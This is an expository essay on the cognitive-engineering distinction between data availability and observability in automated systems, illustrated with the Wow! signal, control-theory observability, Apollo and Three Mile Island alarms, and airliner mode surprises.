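# Data availability versus observability in automated systems

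## The claim that available data does not make a system observable

Cognitive engineering is the study and design of technology around the thinking that people must do with it at work. Much of the research is on settings where a few people supervise a great deal of machinery, such as control rooms, airliner cockpits, operating rooms and mission control. The machinery produces far more data than anyone can read, and when something goes wrong, investigators often find that the data that would have revealed the problem was already on a screen or a printout. Cognitive engineers therefore distinguish data availability from observability. Data availability is the presence of data in some form in some location, whether or not anyone can readily see what it means. Observability is how well feedback helps people work out what the data means. An automated system can make plenty of data available and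 still have poor observability.

The distinction in this form comes from David Woods, of the Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory at Ohio State University, and Nadine Sarter, who by 1998 was at the University of Illinois. Woods had designed joint human-AI systems in the 1980s and then, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' short biography *David Woods*, led studies with NASA on the safety of flight deck automation. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) brought that work together, drawing on conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and full-mission simulator flights. Pilots kept asking what their own aircraft was doing, what it would do next, and why it had just behaved as it did. Woods and Sarter call such episodes automation surprises, in which an automated system acts, or fails to act, in a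 way the people in charge did not expect. Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding when the aircraft misbehaved, for instance by flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off, rather than from the displays about the automation.

A second report, published two months later, dealt with intelligence analysis rather than aviation. The US Air Force wanted help for analysts who were overwhelmed by electronic documents. In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) went back to earlier studies of shuttle mission control, nuclear plants, cockpits and surgical anesthesia to find out why people still complained of data overload after each new round of computing. They describe a "data availability paradox", in which technology keeps making data easier to collect and transmit, and everybody involved agrees that access is a benefit, but the growth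 in access makes it harder to find the data that matter. They quote a 1983 account, by Joyce and Lapinski, of data that was "physically available" but "not operationally effective" because nobody could put the separate bits together, and they remark that most accident investigation reports contain a similar statement.

### What the definition means

Both 1998 reports say that observability refers to "the cognitive work needed to extract meaning from available data". The sensible reading is that a more observable system leaves less of this work to the person. Taken literally, the definition would make a display that took an hour to understand highly observable, which Woods and his co-authors plainly do not mean. Their example of very low observability is the flight mode annunciation, a set of small labels on the pilot's main display that name the automation's current configuration, and they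 complain about how much work these labels require of the crew. One pilot told them that changes can always sneak in "unless you stare at it".

Observability on this reading comes in degrees and depends on both the user and the display. Woods and Sarter describe it as an interplay between a person who knows when to look for what and a system that arranges data to guide attention. Training can therefore increase observability, and someone unfamiliar with the work may learn almost nothing from a display that serves an expert well.

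Woods and colleagues use an example from the 1970s to illustrate how much an expert can supply. The Ohio State–Ohio Wesleyan radio observatory was searching the sky for signals from other civilizations, and its computer printed the results as a page of characters in fifty columns, one for each radio channel. Every twelve seconds the computer added a character to each column to give the signal's strength above the background in standard deviations, using letters for values above 9 (A for 10, B for 11 and so on). In August 1977 Jerry Ehman found the characters 6, E, Q, U, J, 5 in the second column of one of these printouts and wrote "Wow!" in the margin.

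The sequence decodes to 6, 14, 26, 30, 19, 5. It rises and falls just as the reading would if a source fixed among the stars passed through the telescope's beam while the Earth turned. Anyone holding the page had the same data as Ehman, but most people would not have known the code, that years of printouts had held little except low random values, or what an artificial signal ought to look like. The layout helped, since the columns ran side by side and the computer had already converted the raw signal into a measure of how unusual each reading was, but Ehman still had to do most of the interpretation himself. Woods and colleagues take the episode as proof that people can find significance in a mass of data. They also take it as a sign of how fragile the achievement is, because it depends on long experience with one crude representation and because people in similar positions often miss things.

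### Why the same message can mean five different things

Woods and colleagues argue that a piece of data has no fixed meaning. If it had one, designers could make any system observable by printing the meaning next to the number. Their best example is the message "valve X is closed" in a plant that moves material through pipes. The operator should respond to it in quite different ways depending on what else they know.

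| What else the operator knows | What the message means | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | One component is in a certain state | Nothing yet |
| The valve should be open in the current mode of operation | A component is in the wrong position | Correct it |
| Path A to reservoir H runs through valve X | The plant has lost one way of supplying the reservoir | Secure another way, or plan around the loss |
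| Supply along path A is under way, and flow is below target | A running process has a disturbance | Repair it, or cope with the consequences |
| Another path is available, or the reservoir does not matter at the moment | Very little | Attend to something more important |

The words on the screen are the same in every row, but their meaning depends on other data, on what the plant is meant to achieve, and on how far the operator has got in diagnosing the problem. The last factor is easy to overlook. When everyone believes the plant is running normally, an alarm is the first sign of trouble. During a diagnosis, the same alarm counts for or against a hypothesis, or suggests a new one. During a repair, it may mean that the diagnosis behind the repair was wrong.

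Cognitive engineers use the term context sensitivity to mean that the significance of a piece of data depends on other data, recent events and the observer's goals and expectations. This also applies outside machines. During the 1997 civil war in Zaire, analysts read many reports that a town had fallen to the rebels. The fall of Lubumbashi mattered for control of mineral resources, while the fall of Kasindi mattered because it showed that Ugandan forces had crossed the border. Woods and colleagues conclude that data becomes information only when someone connects it both to the events it describes and to what that person expects, wants to do and cares about. They call the idea that information exists in the world independent of anyone's point of view a widespread myth. The later journal version, *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 2002), says that meaning lies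 in how data relates to interests and expectations.

Popular remedies for overload include showing less, ranking items by importance, and having software pick out the important ones. Woods and colleagues call these finesses because they presuppose that somebody can settle what is important before the situation arises. The difficulty of finding the relevant data is also easy to miss in hindsight, because the outcome of an accident fixes which data was relevant and a reviewer can go straight to it. The people on duty had to find that data without knowing the outcome, which was the hard part of the job. Woods and Sarter use the reviewer's baffled question (all the necessary data was available, so why did no one put it together?) as a test for a type of accident they call "going sour", in which people and automation together turn a minor problem into a serious one through how they manage it.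 Showing that the data was available does not establish that a person with the goals and beliefs of the moment could have seen what it meant, which is usually harder to determine.

The absence of a change can also be informative. Woods and colleagues point out that people respond much more to contrasts than to absolute levels. An expected change that doesn't happen is one kind of contrast, such as when an operator opens a valve to fill a tank and the level stays the same. In cognitive engineering, an "event" is either a meaningful change in a process over time or the absence of an expected change. A record that lists only changes will omit the tank's steady level.

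### The critical test

According to both 1998 reports, the critical test of whether a set of displays makes a system observable is whether it "helps practitioners notice more than what they were specifically looking for or expecting". Woods and colleagues add the corollary that a display that shows people only what they expect to see, or only what they ask for, merely makes data available.

A system can answer every question correctly and still not be observable, because a person has to suspect something before asking about it. Designers who move secondary data onto background screens tend to reply that users can call it up if they think it relevant. Woods and colleagues answer that the difficulty is recognizing what might be relevant without already knowing that it is. In ordinary surroundings, peripheral vision and hearing help with this. They pick up a movement or a noise, and the eyes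 turn toward it before the person has formed any question. A computer screen that shows one page at a time gives very little of this help, a problem known as the keyhole effect.

The test cannot be applied by inspecting a screen, because it concerns what people notice. A proper trial needs a realistic situation with something unexpected in it and participants who have had no warning. The test also doesn't specify how much more than the expected people must notice, or how soon. It is deliberately one-sided. A railway timetable does its job very well but would fail, because it is designed to answer questions that travelers already have. Failing the test is a serious fault only where people must catch what they did not foresee, which is the main reason for having a person supervise automation.

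A display could also pass the test simply by making everything flash. Woods and Sarter recognize this danger and list ways in which feedback fails through excess: voice alerts that talk too much in the wrong situations, frequent false alarms, and a loud warning that keeps sounding while the crew struggles with something worse. These all make people notice things, but they also use up attention that people need elsewhere. So the test makes sense only alongside the definition, which covers how much work a display leaves to the person.

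### What better feedback would do

Woods and Sarter doubted that small changes to the existing cockpit mode labels, or instructions to pilots to watch the labels more closely, would achieve much. They asked instead for new kinds of display with three properties.

The displays should be transition-oriented, meaning that they give feedback about events and changes as well as current states. Suppose a household heating controller switches itself from "home" to "away" at noon. Its panel correctly shows "away" all afternoon, but someone who glances at it at two o'clock can tell that something has changed only by remembering what it showed in the morning. If the panel also showed when and why the switch happened, the person wouldn't need to remember. The controller's two settings are modes, which are configurations of an automated system that determine how it behaves and interprets inputs. Airliners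 have many more modes than this controller.

Woods and Sarter also wanted feedback to show crews what should happen next and when, whereas the cockpit displays of the time mostly showed the present configuration. Their model was the moving map, an instrument pilots already had, which shows the aircraft's horizontal situation and how it will develop. If someone has entered a wrong waypoint, the map shows the wrong turn well before the aircraft makes it. No equally good display existed for climbs and descents, and they concede that one would be much harder to design because vertical navigation involves all three spatial dimensions plus time.

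The third property is a pattern-based display, which lets pilots spot an abnormal condition at a glance without reading each value and combining the values in their heads. In some old engine rooms, engineers achieved this by rotating each round gauge in its mounting until the needle pointed straight up at the normal value. They could then notice one leaning needle in a row of upright ones without reading any numbers.

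A harder example in the same report shows why these properties cannot simply be added to an existing system. When ice builds up on one wing or an engine loses power, the aircraft starts to pull to one side, and the autopilot corrects for it. The correction grows with the pull, so the flight path that the pilots are watching stays where it should be. Eventually the autopilot nears the limit of what it can do, and the crew has to take over late and unprepared, with the aircraft badly out of balance. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control. A human copilot would have said earlier that the aircraft was getting hard to hold.

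An alarm set to sound at a fixed level of correction tends to come too early or too late, and a sound that accompanied every correction would soon become unbearable for the crew. Woods and Sarter want feedback that escalates gradually as the automation takes more extreme action, but they leave open what counts as extreme, since that also depends on context. They are firmer that designers who add a new indication for each problem as it turns up will produce more displays, symbols and alarms, and so more available data, without better feedback.

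### The same word in control theory

Long before this, engineers were using the term observability in a mathematical sense that Rudolf Kálmán introduced for linear systems. In control theory, a system is observable if its internal state can be computed from its outputs over time. The two ideas are similar enough to be confused, but they can differ greatly.

The state of an object moving along a straight track consists of two numbers, position and velocity. The matrix A describes how the state changes when no force acts. Position changes at a rate equal to the velocity, and velocity does not change, so A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The matrix C describes what the sensors measure. If they measure only position, C is the single row (1, 0). To check observability, an engineer builds the observability matrix by stacking C on top of the product CA. CA is (0, 1), so the stacked matrix has the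 rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the matrix has rank 2. This is full rank because the state has two unknowns, so the system is observable in the control-theory sense. Yadav's common-sense explanation in *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design* is that anyone with a record of position can differentiate it to get velocity.

For a state with n variables, the engineer continues the stack down to C times the (n−1)th power of A. Stanford University's *Observability and state estimation* states that the system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n. The system fails this test if a speedometer replaces the position sensor, because C becomes (0, 1), CA becomes (0, 0), and the rank drops to 1. Yadav notes that one cannot determine the object's position from velocity alone without knowing where it started.

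Suppose the position sensor's display reads 100 meters, and a second later 103. A computer can recover the state with the method in Hogg's *Observability and Reconstructability* (2025), which collects as many successive outputs as there are unknowns and multiplies them by the inverse of the observability matrix. For readings one second apart, that matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). This gives two equations, position = 100 and position + velocity = 103, so the velocity is 3 meters per second. But a person who glances at the display sees only "103". To get the velocity, that person must have looked a second earlier, remembered the number, known how much time had passed and done the subtraction. An arrow on the display whose length grew with speed would remove this work without changing the rank of the matrix.

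The mathematical property depends only on A and C. It is a yes-or-no matter, and no observer with goals or a wandering eye comes into it. Full rank certifies that the outputs contain enough to determine the state, which makes it a close relative of data availability, and a useful one: where the rank falls short, no display built on those outputs alone can show people the missing part, and the remedy is another sensor. The calculation also takes for granted that A is correct. If the object hits a patch of gravel that the model leaves out, the same formula gives a wrong starting velocity that looks as respectable as a right one. Observability in Woods and Sarter's sense is about noticing departures from what people expect, and a good many of those are moments when somebody's model has stopped being true. (Software engineers have since adopted the word for their own monitoring tools, with a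 meaning that borrows from control theory.)

### Seeing what a machine is doing, and being able to change it

Even when a display lets an operator see early that the automation is about to do something unwise, the operator still needs a way to act on it. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that designers must build two characteristics into automated agents from the beginning. The first is observability, which they describe as users' ability to see what an agent is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process. The second is directability, the ability to redirect the machine's activities fluently when users recognize a need to intervene.

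The NASA report already contained the reasoning behind the pair. In it, Woods and Sarter call visibility "only one side of the coin". Users who can see into a machine's reasoning but cannot steer it may be able to point out what is wrong with its solution, yet have no remedy except switching it off. Many systems offer only fully automatic or fully manual operation. In automatic operation the machine cannot use what the person knows, and after a takeover the person works without the machine's help, typically when the situation is already getting worse. Woods and Sarter want an intermediate option that lets a user correct one part of a plan, or its general direction, while the machine carries on with the rest. The two characteristics can therefore fail separately. An accident in which nobody intervened is not by itself evidence of poor feedback, because the crew may have seen the problem but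 lacked the means to do anything about it.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) adapted the idea in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work jointly with people, which they applied in a virtual robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The method has three requirements: observability, predictability and directability. They define observability as making the pertinent aspects of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, observable to others. The definition is slightly circular, but it also includes the ability to observe and interpret the signals, so a robot that broadcasts its status in a form nobody can read does not meet the requirement. The requirement applies to people too, since a robot may need to observe its human partner. Christoffersen and Woods count the machine's next move as part of observability,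 whereas Johnson and colleagues treat predictability as a separate requirement.

They also make explicit what the 1998 reports only imply, that the designer's goal is sufficient observability for the work that people and machines must do together. More is not always better, because too much information can be as much of a problem as too little. Observability therefore depends on the task. A log with enough detail for an engineer to diagnose last week's failure may be useless to an operator who has thirty seconds to prevent another.

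The cases that follow range from alarm panels in the 1960s and 1970s to the activity records of AI agents, and the same questions apply to each. What data existed at the time, and where? How much work did it take to interpret the data without knowing the outcome? Who noticed what, and when, and did the display or the trouble itself alert them? What feedback would have been better?

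## Alarm panels in Apollo mission control and at Three Mile Island

An alarm is about the simplest feedback a machine can give. An engineer decides in advance which limit matters, and a light comes on or a buzzer sounds when a reading crosses it. Controllers in the Apollo program and operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant found that alarms could still leave them to work out nearly everything themselves.

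### Alarms in the Apollo program

In November 1969 lightning struck Apollo 12 less than a minute after launch. Woods and colleagues quote a controller's recollection, taken from Murray and Cox's history of the program, that all the alarm lights came on together and "were absolutely no help at all" in telling what had gone wrong. One light alone would have pointed to a fault in a particular system, but all of them together showed only that something serious had happened. John Aaron, the controller responsible for the electrical systems, learned more from the telemetry, even though it was garbled. Like Ehman with his radio printout, he relied on a pattern he remembered. He had seen the same odd readings in a ground test about a year before, and he had the crew move a switch that restored the data.

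Four months earlier, during the Apollo 11 landing, the trouble had come from a single alarm. An astronaut reported that a buzzer and a light had gone off and that the computer display showed the code 1202. Mission control's first replies all amounted to asking what a 1202 was. The code meant that the guidance computer had more jobs than it could hold, but knowing this was not enough to decide what to do. According to Woods and colleagues, a program alarm could come from a trivial problem or from one that required abandoning the landing at once, and even a single code could mean many different things.

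The controllers had learned about these alarms shortly before the mission and had written rules for responding to them. They would ignore a milder alarm if it occurred only once, or if it kept recurring but the other indicators looked good. If it kept recurring and the other indicators did not look good, the crew should abort. For certain other alarms, the crew should abort after a single occurrence.

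To apply these rules, a controller needed to know which alarm it was, how often it had occurred and how the rest of the spacecraft was doing. The code only identified the alarm, so the controllers had to keep count and check the other indicators themselves while the module was descending. The 1202 came back several times, the other indicators stayed good, and the landing went ahead. The controllers had done part of the interpretation in advance, but under the rules they still had to judge during the descent whether the other indicators were "okay".

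### The first hours at Three Mile Island

In a plant like Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, water under high pressure carries heat from the reactor to steam generators, where the heat boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, keeps the pressure high enough to stop the reactor's water from boiling. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held.

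Just after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The reactor's coolant heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as it should. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds into the accident. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the total, left through the valve and the plant's let-down piping.

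Two operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, were in the Three Mile Island control room when the first alarm sounded. Within minutes there were 100. Faust said afterwards, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The President's Commission found that the panel had no system for suppressing unimportant signals, and that some key indicators were where the operators could not see them. A shift supervisor testified to the Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind events.

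The panel had no direct indication of the relief valve's position. Its light for the valve showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it. When the power went off, so did the light, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. This was a failure of data availability. The operators could not have determined the valve's position from the light, however carefully they read it, and the remedy was a sensor on the valve.

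The operators could have inferred the leak, however, from other data that did reach them.

| When | What the operators could see or hear | What it indicated | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first minutes | Coolant pressure falling while the pressurizer level rose | Coolant escaping and, later, steam forming in the reactor | The system had too much water |
| Throughout the first two hours | A hot drain pipe below the relief valve, at about 230°F as the shift supervisor recalled and up to 285°F in the recorded data | An open valve | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening |
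| 4:11 a.m. | An alarm for high water in the sump, the pit at the bottom of the reactor's containment building | A leak or break | Water of unknown origin, which they should not pump outside |
| 4:20 a.m. | A neutron count above normal | Steam bubbles in the core | They did not recognize it |
| Shortly after 5:00 a.m. | Coolant pumps shaking violently | Pumps moving steam as well as water | A danger to the pumps, which they shut down |

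The misreading in the first row did the most harm. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, because that would make pressure harder to control. Frederick saw the level climbing, concluded that the injection was excessive, shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute later, the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the level rose further and seemed to confirm that there was plenty of water. The level gauge was working, but a high level no longer meant that the reactor was full.

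The drain pipe is a harder case to judge, because the crew did look at its temperature. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve. But the pipe normally ran hot because of a slight leak, and William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of 198°F and just over 200°F from ordinary operation. Zewe also knew that the valve had opened briefly, so he expected the pipe to be hot and to cool slowly. He was wrong, but his explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes. The crew could have tested it by watching the temperature over time, because the pipe would have cooled if the valve had closed. A display that plotted the temperature against the expected cooling would have shown that the pipe was staying hot.

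The operators used the panel much better when they already knew what to look for. Fourteen seconds into the accident, one of them noted that the emergency feedwater pumps were running, but missed two lights showing that valves downstream of the pumps were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes in, someone discovered that no water was reaching the steam generators. Faust scanned the panel for the valve lights, saw that the two valves were closed, and opened them. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

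George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and noticed that the level was high while the pressure was low, a combination he had never seen before and could not explain. During a conference call shortly after 6:00, Leland Rogers, the site representative of the reactor's manufacturer, asked whether the operators had shut the block valve, a backup that could stop the flow if the relief valve stuck open. They closed it at 6:22. It is uncertain whether Rogers's question was the reason. Frederick testified at one point that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and at another that the crew could think of nothing else to try. They did not restore high-pressure injection for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core was out of the water.

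### Three diagnoses of data overload

Woods and colleagues stress that the two sides of the data availability paradox, the benefit of more data and the difficulty of finding what matters, have the same cause. In an alarm system, each sensor may be worth having, but each also adds a light that can come on during a widespread disturbance. Woods and colleagues note that the problem is older than computer displays, citing Three Mile Island, although computers have since spread it to many more kinds of work.

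Developers usually respond to overload with more technology. Woods and colleagues describe a pattern in which developers promise that a new system will reduce errors and costs, calm doubts by calling it an optional aid, and study the users' work only when development runs into trouble. What developers build next depends on how they diagnose overload, and Woods and colleagues distinguish three diagnoses.

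The first is clutter, meaning too much on display. In the early 1980s this idea led to guidelines on how full a screen should be, and one put the optimum at 18 percent of the available pixels. Woods and colleagues reply with an observation by the psychologist Max Wertheimer. Looking out of a window, he remarked that he could, for the sake of theory, count 327 shades of brightness and color, but that he saw sky, house and trees. People take in organized objects, so the number of elements is a poor measure of how hard a display is to read. Extra marks can even reduce clutter if they help to group the rest.

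Another diagnosis is a workload bottleneck, in which people have more items than they can examine in the time available, as when an analyst has thousands of reports to read. This leads developers to automate some of the reading. Woods and colleagues consider the diagnosis useful but incomplete, because an automated tool creates new work, such as deciding when to trust it and keeping track of what it is doing.

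They put most weight on the third diagnosis, that people cannot tell beforehand which data will turn out to be significant. The accident at Three Mile Island supports this diagnosis. Clutter and a bottleneck seem to explain the first few minutes, when two operators at the panel faced 100 alarms, but they explain the next two hours less well. The crew knew the drain pipe was hot and had an explanation for it. Frederick took a telephone call reporting more than six feet of water in the sump, queried the control room computer and got the same answer. Fewer lights might have helped them think, but the crew had already picked out these data and still could not tell what the data meant.

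### Four ways around the problem

Woods and colleagues list four finesses and say that designers have tried all of them on alarm systems with minimal success. The term is partly complimentary, because each finesse can reduce the data to an amount that experienced people can manage, at least in the situations its designers had in mind.

The simplest response to too much data is to show less of it, but data that seldom matters may be decisive in a particular case. Woods and colleagues cite a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult because the critical piece of data is usually unimportant. Later events can also make data important. Before 1997, reports about Laurent Kabila's ties to leaders in Uganda and Rwanda would have seemed minor, but they helped to explain the civil war in Zaire once he emerged as head of the rebels. If such data is moved to secondary screens, operators have to find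 it again when they need it.

Ranking by fixed importance keeps the data but sorts it into two or three levels, with the top level most prominent. Designers have to compare very different kinds of data on one scale, which requires assuming that some situations matter more than others. This can hide an important signal. The drain pipe's temperature was high in normal operation, so an engineer ranking signals by how often they had indicated trouble would have had good reason to put it near the bottom. The suppression system that the President's Commission noted was missing might have silenced many of the 100 alarms and the drain pipe signal too.

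A third technique is to have a machine work out what matters. In the mid-1980s, developers connected diagnostic programs directly to streams of sensor data. Until then, people had picked out the significant findings and entered them, a step nobody had paid much attention to. Without it, the programs applied their full reasoning power to every change and were immediately overloaded with data. Developers had to add a first stage that compared each change with a model of the influences acting on the process and passed on only unexpected changes or unexpected absences of change. In the later version of their argument, Woods and colleagues add that any such model is only approximate outside trivial settings, so it can fail in circumstances its designers did not consider. In an emergency, the program also becomes one more source for a busy crew to attend to.

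The last finesse, used mainly in document search, substitutes statistical cues such as word counts for meaning. These cues correspond only loosely to meaning. "ESA" can be the European Space Agency or the Executive Suite Association, while "failed", "exploded" and "was destroyed" may all describe the same rocket launch. Woods and colleagues report that users often prefer a list sorted by date or source to one sorted by a relevance score, because they can see how it was sorted and know how to use it. When software plots documents on a map by squeezing four or more dimensions onto a flat screen, two documents can appear side by side without being alike, and people will read meaning into the closeness anyway.

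### Who decides what to highlight

Instead of these techniques, Woods and colleagues favor model-based displays, which organize data around how the process works, and expectation-based displays, which highlight departures from expected or typical behavior. But someone has to choose the model and define what is expected before anything goes wrong. If nobody can know beforehand which data will matter, nobody may be able to know which departures will matter either, and highlighting them may be no better than ranking by fixed importance. Woods and colleagues concede part of this by saying that designers must know which relationships, events and contrasts are informative in which contexts.

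Part of their answer is that emphasizing information does less damage than removing it. People can recover from a misplaced spotlight by shifting their attention, since the rest of the scene is still visible, but a misplaced filter hides what they would need to recover. The later version by Woods and colleagues also proposes roles in which software need not always be right. An analyst might mark a report as "conflicting" and have the computer reorganize the other reports accordingly. The computer might also show source, date and length separately and leave the analyst to judge quality, or act as a critic and suggest other hypotheses.

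If the Three Mile Island panel had plotted the coolant's pressure against its temperature, with a line marking where water boils, the operators would have seen the plotted point reach that line about five and a half minutes into the accident. Hot water boils when it loses enough pressure, whatever the cause, so the display's designer would not have needed to foresee a stuck valve or a misleading light. The designer would have needed to know only the relationship between pressure and boiling point, which is the same in every accident, rather than predict which alarm would matter in the next one.

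Designers still have to decide something in advance, and Woods and colleagues list the "catches" themselves. With a model-based display, nobody can be sure that the model fits the situation. Operators reading the pressurizer gauge relied on a simple model, in which the level indicated the amount of water in the system, and the model failed when they most needed it. Experts also tend to go back to the raw data when uncertainty is high and mistakes would be serious, so the raw data has to remain available. For expectation-based displays, the expectations are hard to compute. Even the cooling curve for the drain pipe would have had to allow for how long the valve should have been open and how much heat the usual leak supplied. Other methods that use context to compute relevance may be incomplete, and each new kind of display has to be custom-designed for one setting.

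The reply therefore works best for engineered systems, where physical laws limit what can happen. Woods and colleagues rank processes by how definitively anyone can model them, with power plants and aircraft at one end, the human body in the middle and organizations at the other. A display of what a rebel army "should" do next would depend much more on its designer's opinions than a boiling line does. Their 1998 report leaves most of the design techniques to later work, so it gives reasons to expect that people would notice more with such displays, but no trial showing that they do. The later version suggests one challenge to include in such a trial, new information that overturns what participants have already been told. To test the objection, the trial would also need a fault that the display's designers had not thought of.

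## Flight mode indications on automated airliners

An airline crew has to work out the state of both the aircraft and the automation flying it, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had to work out only the state of the plant. The automation changes mode many times during a flight, and the crew can read the current mode at any moment from a row of short text labels on the main display. Even so, pilots have flown for some time in a mode they did not know was active, and occasionally they have flown into the ground while unaware of it.

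### The autopilot, the flight management system and their modes

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to reach and hold targets such as a heading or an altitude. The autothrottle sets engine power. The flight management system is a computer that can direct both. Before departure, the pilots type in a route with its altitudes and speeds, and the computer can then supply one target after another without further instructions.

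Pilots instruct the automation in two places. They use the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons just below the windshield, to set single targets and choose how the aircraft should reach them. They use the control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, to enter and revise the stored flight plan, which fills many pages of the display.

Each way of reaching a target is a mode. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways of changing altitude with the Boeing 737-300's flight management system. In vertical speed mode, the pilot sets a rate in feet per minute, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold that rate, and the autothrottle controls the airspeed. In level change mode, the engines go to climb power or to idle and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the airspeed, so the aircraft climbs or descends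 at whatever rate results. In vertical navigation mode, the computer calculates a path from the stored plan and follows it.

Flight mode annunciations are labels, each a few letters long, that show the autothrottle's mode, the modes controlling the aircraft's lateral and vertical path, and the autopilot's status. Some name a mode that is only armed, meaning it will take over when a certain condition is met. On a Boeing 747-400 in cruise, the aircraft will start descending at the planned point if the label is VNAV PTH, but not if it is VNAV ALT.

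The mode labels are accurate, but to predict what the aircraft will do next, a pilot has to combine them with the targets on the mode control panel, the route on the map display and a good deal of knowledge about how the modes work. A pilot who doesn't do this can easily make a mode error, an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one.

### How a mode changes without a command

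On early automated aircraft, the mode changed only when a pilot changed it. Later systems also change modes when the aircraft reaches a target or to keep it within safe limits. This can happen during a climb in the 737-300, for example.

1. The crew selects vertical speed mode and sets a high rate of climb.
2. The autopilot raises the nose to hold the rate, and the autothrottle adds power to hold the airspeed.
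3. As the air gets thinner, the engines can no longer supply enough power for both, and the airspeed falls.
4. When the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the system switches to level change mode.
5. The autopilot now uses the nose to protect the airspeed. The nose drops, and the aircraft climbs much more slowly than the crew asked.

The crew gives its last command at the first step, and the label changes at the fourth. A pilot who has no reason to expect a change has no particular reason to look at the label then. Woods and Sarter call this an indirect mode change, in which the system changes its own status and behavior because of its internal logic, the conditions it senses, or how it interprets a pilot's input.

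The last of these causes contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The A320 had a mode called open descent, in which the engines went to idle, the autopilot lowered the nose to hold the selected speed, and the altitude limits in the stored plan no longer applied. A pilot could enter it deliberately by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. Pulling the speed knob also worked if the aircraft was in expedite mode. The automation began to level off when the aircraft came within 200 feet of its selected altitude, and if the pilot selected a lower altitude during this phase, open descent also started, immediately.

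As Sarter and Woods reconstruct the accident, the pilot selected a lower altitude without realizing that the aircraft was already within those 200 feet. The pilot therefore expected no change of mode and probably did not watch the labels closely. With the engines at idle, the aircraft could keep its speed only by descending steeply. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late to recover. The display had shown the new mode, but a pilot would have needed to foresee the change to know when to check.

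### What pilots reported and what they could predict

For a survey published in 1992, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it still had modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots who had never flown another computerized airliner, 72 percent reported surprises, compared with 42 percent of those who had.

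Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those who had experienced surprises may have been more likely to reply. But Earl Wiener had given the same two statements to volunteer Boeing 757 pilots a few years earlier, and about 55 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft still reported surprises.

Twenty-eight of the pilots' reports concerned uncommanded mode changes, most often from vertical speed to level change. Another 38 concerned how vertical navigation mode calculated and followed its path. In one of these, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time they had worked out why and started the descent themselves,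 they were well above the planned path. The computer then commanded a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to it, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

The crew could have looked up the stored altitude in the control display unit at any time, and their map showed where the descent should begin. But neither display showed that, with this entry, the aircraft would fly straight past that point.

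Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The trainees soon mastered routine tasks, but many could not apply what they knew to an unusual situation. This led to an experiment, published in 1994, in which 20 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, and asked questions during quiet parts of the flight.

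Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the ordinary tasks, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. Most of the pilots had trouble with the situations below.

| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | How the 20 pilots did |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 4 included this step; 16 left it out |
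| Predicting the main labels during takeoff | N1 shows that the autothrottle is setting takeoff power; THR HOLD shows that the pilot can now move the throttles | 5 expected both, 12 expected one, 3 expected neither |
| Knowing when the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | It becomes available below 2,000 feet | 5 knew the altitude |
| Leaving approach mode after the aircraft has locked onto the runway's radio beams | Three methods work, and pressing the approach button again is not one of them | 3 knew all three methods; 7 knew none |
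| Losing the glideslope, the beam that guides the descent | The aircraft continues at its current rate of descent | About half knew this; some took minutes to notice the loss |

Most of these results measure what pilots know rather than what they notice, since the experimenters asked pilots what they would do or expected to see. Three of the 16 pilots who left out the autothrottle remembered it when asked about it directly. They had the knowledge but had not applied it to the situation, which psychologists call inert knowledge.

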